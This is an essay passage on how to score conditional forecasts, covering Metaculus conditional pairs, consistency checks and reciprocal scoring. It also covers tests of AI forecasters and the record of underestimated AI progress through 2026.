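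Voiding also gives forecasters less reason to think hard. On an ordinary question, being 20 percentage points off adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score. If the answer has only a 10% chance of counting, the same error adds 0.004, so a busy forecaster should spend the time on something else. Organizers could weight these questions ten times as heavily to make up for this, but then a few lucky results could decide the ranking.

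Metaculus asks for forecasts on both branches of a conditional question, so that one of them is always scored. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains the scoring with the example about Bing and Alphabet. If Bing doesn't reach a 5% market share and Alphabet's value falls below $1 trillion, the platform scores only the 44% forecast for a world in which Bing falls short, which would have a Brier score of 0.31. The accuracy of the 56% forecast, for a world in which Bing reaches 5%, can't be checked. Metaculus later allowed numerical outcomes too, though the condition must still be a yes-or-no question.

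Scoring one forecast from each conditional pair is of limited use when the condition is unlikely. If the condition has a 10% chance, nine times out of ten the scored forecast is the one for the condition not holding, which is nearly the same as the unconditional forecast. For example, someone who gives an outcome a 30% chance overall, and 60% if the condition holds, must give it about 27% if it doesn't. Scoring the 27% shows very little about whether the 60% was sensible.

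Forecasts of distant outcomes are even harder to score. McCaslin and colleagues put four of their most informative questions about AI risk on Metaculus, each paired with the question of whether AI will cause human extinction before 2100. Some of the conditions may be settled fairly soon, but a forecast that extinction won't happen can't be scored until 2100, and if extinction does happen, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

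Prediction markets refund conditional bets when the condition isn't met, which Alexander gives as one reason they have been slow to offer such bets. The refund doesn't compensate traders for having their money tied up. Suppose a trader puts $1,000 into a conditional market for a year and expects a 20% profit if the condition is met. If the condition has a 10% chance of being met, the expected profit is $20, or 2%, which may be less than a savings account would pay.

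### Checking whether the answers fit together

Before outcomes are known, researchers can still check a forecaster's answers for contradictions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked eight language models sets of related questions, one at a time, and tested the answers against ten rules of probability. One rule is that P(A) × P(B | A) must equal P(A and B). For example, a model that gives a law a 40% chance of passing, and a company a 50% chance of moving abroad if the law passes, must give a 20% chance to both happening.

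They measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. They compared these scores with the models' accuracy on real questions settled by August 2024. In the table, a correlation near 1 means the models that broke a rule most badly also made the least accurate forecasts.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions based on news articles |
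|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with a third event | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| The law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |

Consistency with the multiplication rule for conditional forecasts was a good guide to accuracy, while consistency with the law of total probability was a poor one. A possible reason is that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies the last two rules in the table but not the first, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. The ranking isn't very secure, because only a few models took part and, on a second measure of inconsistency, the law of total probability had a correlation of 0.77 for the platform questions.

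OpenAI's o1-mini, a model built for reasoning, still failed the multiplication check on 41% of the platform questions and 66% of the news questions. Its forecasts failed if they were at least as inconsistent as giving the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to obey particular consistency rules, the forecasts became more consistent with those rules, but not reliably more consistent with others or more accurate. Forecasters can also be consistent and still disagree widely. Blake, the skeptic in the adversarial collaboration, and Yael, the concerned participant, each gave answers that obey the law of total probability almost exactly, yet their estimates of the risk differ more than a hundredfold. At least one of them must be badly wrong, and consistency checks can't show which.

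### Scoring forecasters against each other

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's answers. This method is very useful for conditional questions because the organizers can score every answer immediately, even if the condition never comes true.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021, participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One randomly chosen group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win the same prizes regardless of performance. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's. When the researchers scored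 each person's whole range, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But the participants had good reason to expect superforecasters to be roughly right about the price of oil in four weeks, whereas nobody knows whose forecasts of a catastrophe in 2100 are accurate enough to be worth predicting.

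The method can also penalize people for disagreeing. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to put a risk at 20% but expects the other group's median to be 2%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, the forecaster expects to score best by answering 2%, and the organizers never learn of the 20% estimate. The researchers' remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same overlooked article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

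Reciprocal scoring works for facts that anyone could look up, but it does little to correct a mistake that nearly everyone shares. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected spending on AI training to grow far more slowly than it did. If the organizers had used reciprocal scoring for that question, anyone who correctly expected faster growth would have lost points for saying so.

Forecasters could also agree on their answers in advance, though keeping team membership secret makes this harder. Or they could all settle on a lazy answer such as zero, which is less likely if everyone must contribute to a visible discussion. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. This seems right, because forecasters' results on short-term questions give some idea of whose long-term answers should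 be used as the target.

### Are people worse at conditional questions?

Few, if any, published studies seem to compare people's accuracy on conditional and unconditional questions. The obvious source of data would be Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a 14-month tournament of about 60 conditional questions. But comparing average scores wouldn't show whether the conditional format itself affects accuracy, because the conditional questions might have been about less predictable events.

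The closest evidence comes from the experiment with colored balls, where people who had to imagine a draw were less accurate than those who saw it. Organizers could run a similar test on real events by asking half of a panel for the chance of A and the other half for the chance of A if B happens, then comparing the accuracy of the two halves on every question where B comes true. The second half should do better because it has an extra piece of correct information. If it didn't, the condition would not be improving people's forecasts.

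### How AI forecasters handle conditions

AI forecasters have been tested more directly. In one test, about a year before Alexander reported it in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed wouldn't guess whether current models are better or worse at conditional questions than an average smart person. The institute expects its new benchmark to provide a better measure within a few months.

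In a test using simulated worlds, Lee and colleagues gave 24 models a fact about the rest of a Freeciv game and scored their new forecasts. These typically missed the true probability by about 34 percentage points (converted from squared errors). A forecaster who ignored the fact and used the frequency of similar events in other games would have missed by about 25 points, and no model did better than that.

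This looks like a failure at conditional forecasting, but the models did no better on ordinary questions about the same game. There they typically missed by 38 points, against 27 for the frequency in other games. Their main trouble was apparently with Freeciv. (Some of the error was unavoidable, because the models saw only a written report of each game rather than the full saved game.)

A smaller pilot in June 2026 suggests that conditional wording wasn't the problem either. Lee and colleagues altered saved games, for example by turning one civilization into a republic, and told the models about the change. On average, this information brought each of nine models' forecasts closer to what happened in the altered games. Adding a dummy condition barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score (0.165, compared with 0.169 without it). With the real change of government, its score rose to 0.360,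 worse than the 0.25 it would have received for always answering 50%. At least in this pilot, the model's difficulty was in predicting the effects of a new government.

Models do better when the consequences are well understood. In a third simulation, they forecast how many people a disease would infect if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models in the analysis beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and the more capable models tended to do better. Epidemiologists have written about vaccines and outbreaks for a century, but no comparable literature exists on the effects of capping AI companies' computing power.

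In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but whose trend might suddenly change. Many of the conditions people want to ask about, such as a chip embargo during an AI boom, describe this kind of change.

Success on ordinary questions is also weaker evidence than it may seem, partly because forecasters can sometimes copy a market price, which conditional questions seldom have. In February 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the institute's main benchmark by 2028. The institute reported in July that AI had already matched them. But in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters was still ahead of the best bots on questions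 about January to May 2026. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that many of the benchmark's questions come with a market price, and that 442 of the forecasters tested on those questions would have scored better by copying it.

Companies already sell conditional forecasts made by AI. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a system that takes an outcome, such as an AI company's revenue in 2027, and a condition, such as the US tightening export controls on computing power. The system forecasts the outcome with and without the condition in a single run, and gives one explanation covering both. Forecasts from two separate runs might differ for reasons unrelated to the condition, such as different assumptions about the economy.

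Forecasting both branches together should make the difference between them more meaningful, but it doesn't make either forecast accurate. FutureSearch advises users that if the two answers are nearly the same, the condition doesn't really affect the outcome, but the answers would also be nearly the same if the AI had failed to take the condition into account.

### The record on AI itself

Most conditional forecasts about AI are too new or too long-term to have a track record, so the best baseline is the accuracy of unconditional ones. Todd's October 2026 review showed that those were mostly underestimates. LEAP's panelists also gave underestimates in a survey at the end of 2025, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

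| Question | Forecast | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
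| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 | Todd |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 | Top human and AI forecasters, summer 2026: 5% | September 2026 | Alexander |

(The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million reward.)

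Some of these rows are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than they look. One commenter noted that the programming score was for a set of only 15 problems, so the jump to 33% meant solving five of them. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so a single such event doesn't prove the forecast wrong. The rows are also closer to one large mistake than to five separate ones, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI in 2025 would have got most of them wrong for that reason.

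Forecasters' recent errors are mainly about what AI can do. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In 2023, Metaculus found that its users' forecasts about AI had clearly beaten naive baselines.

### Would asking about drivers have located the mistake?

Because the organizers of the 2022 tournament had also asked about spending and algorithms, Hadshar could show that superforecasters had underestimated both. In March 2025, Todd predicted that four drivers would keep improving AI through 2028: training on more data and computing power, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), giving models longer to think, and building software that lets them act as agents. All four have done so so far, but about half of Todd's estimates of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 were too low. A survey that asked only about the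 drivers would not have revealed those errors.

Todd's errors were in predicting results from the drivers. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and it was unclear whether that would last, so Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also misjudged how steady progress affects test scores. Raising a score from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as raising it from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%.

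Conditional questions could have separated these two errors. Suppose a forecaster expects a score of 20% if the old trend returns and 60% if the new, faster one continues, thinks the two equally likely, and answers 40%. The new trend continues, and the score is 60%. The forecaster's single answer was 20 points too low, but their conditional forecast for the faster trend was exactly right. Their only error was being unsure that the trend would continue. Someone who had misunderstood test scores might instead have predicted 35% for the faster trend, which would have been visible as a separate mistake.

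LEAP's survey at the end of 2025 came close to doing this. LEAP asked experts about both the programming test and the total capacity of the world's largest data centers. The median expert expected capacity to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024 and within the International Energy Agency's range of projections. So the experts who expected such slow progress in programming also expected a large expansion of computing power. This suggests that they, too, underestimated the effect of the drivers, but we can't confirm it because LEAP didn't ask them to forecast the programming score at a given level of capacity.

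The institute could ask for such conditional forecasts, with a deadline a year away and conditions that each have a fair chance of coming true. It would then have enough scores to learn whether its panelists understand how more computing power improves AI capabilities while computing power grows at roughly the present rate. It still wouldn't know how accurate their forecasts are for a world where that growth stops, unless the growth actually stopped.
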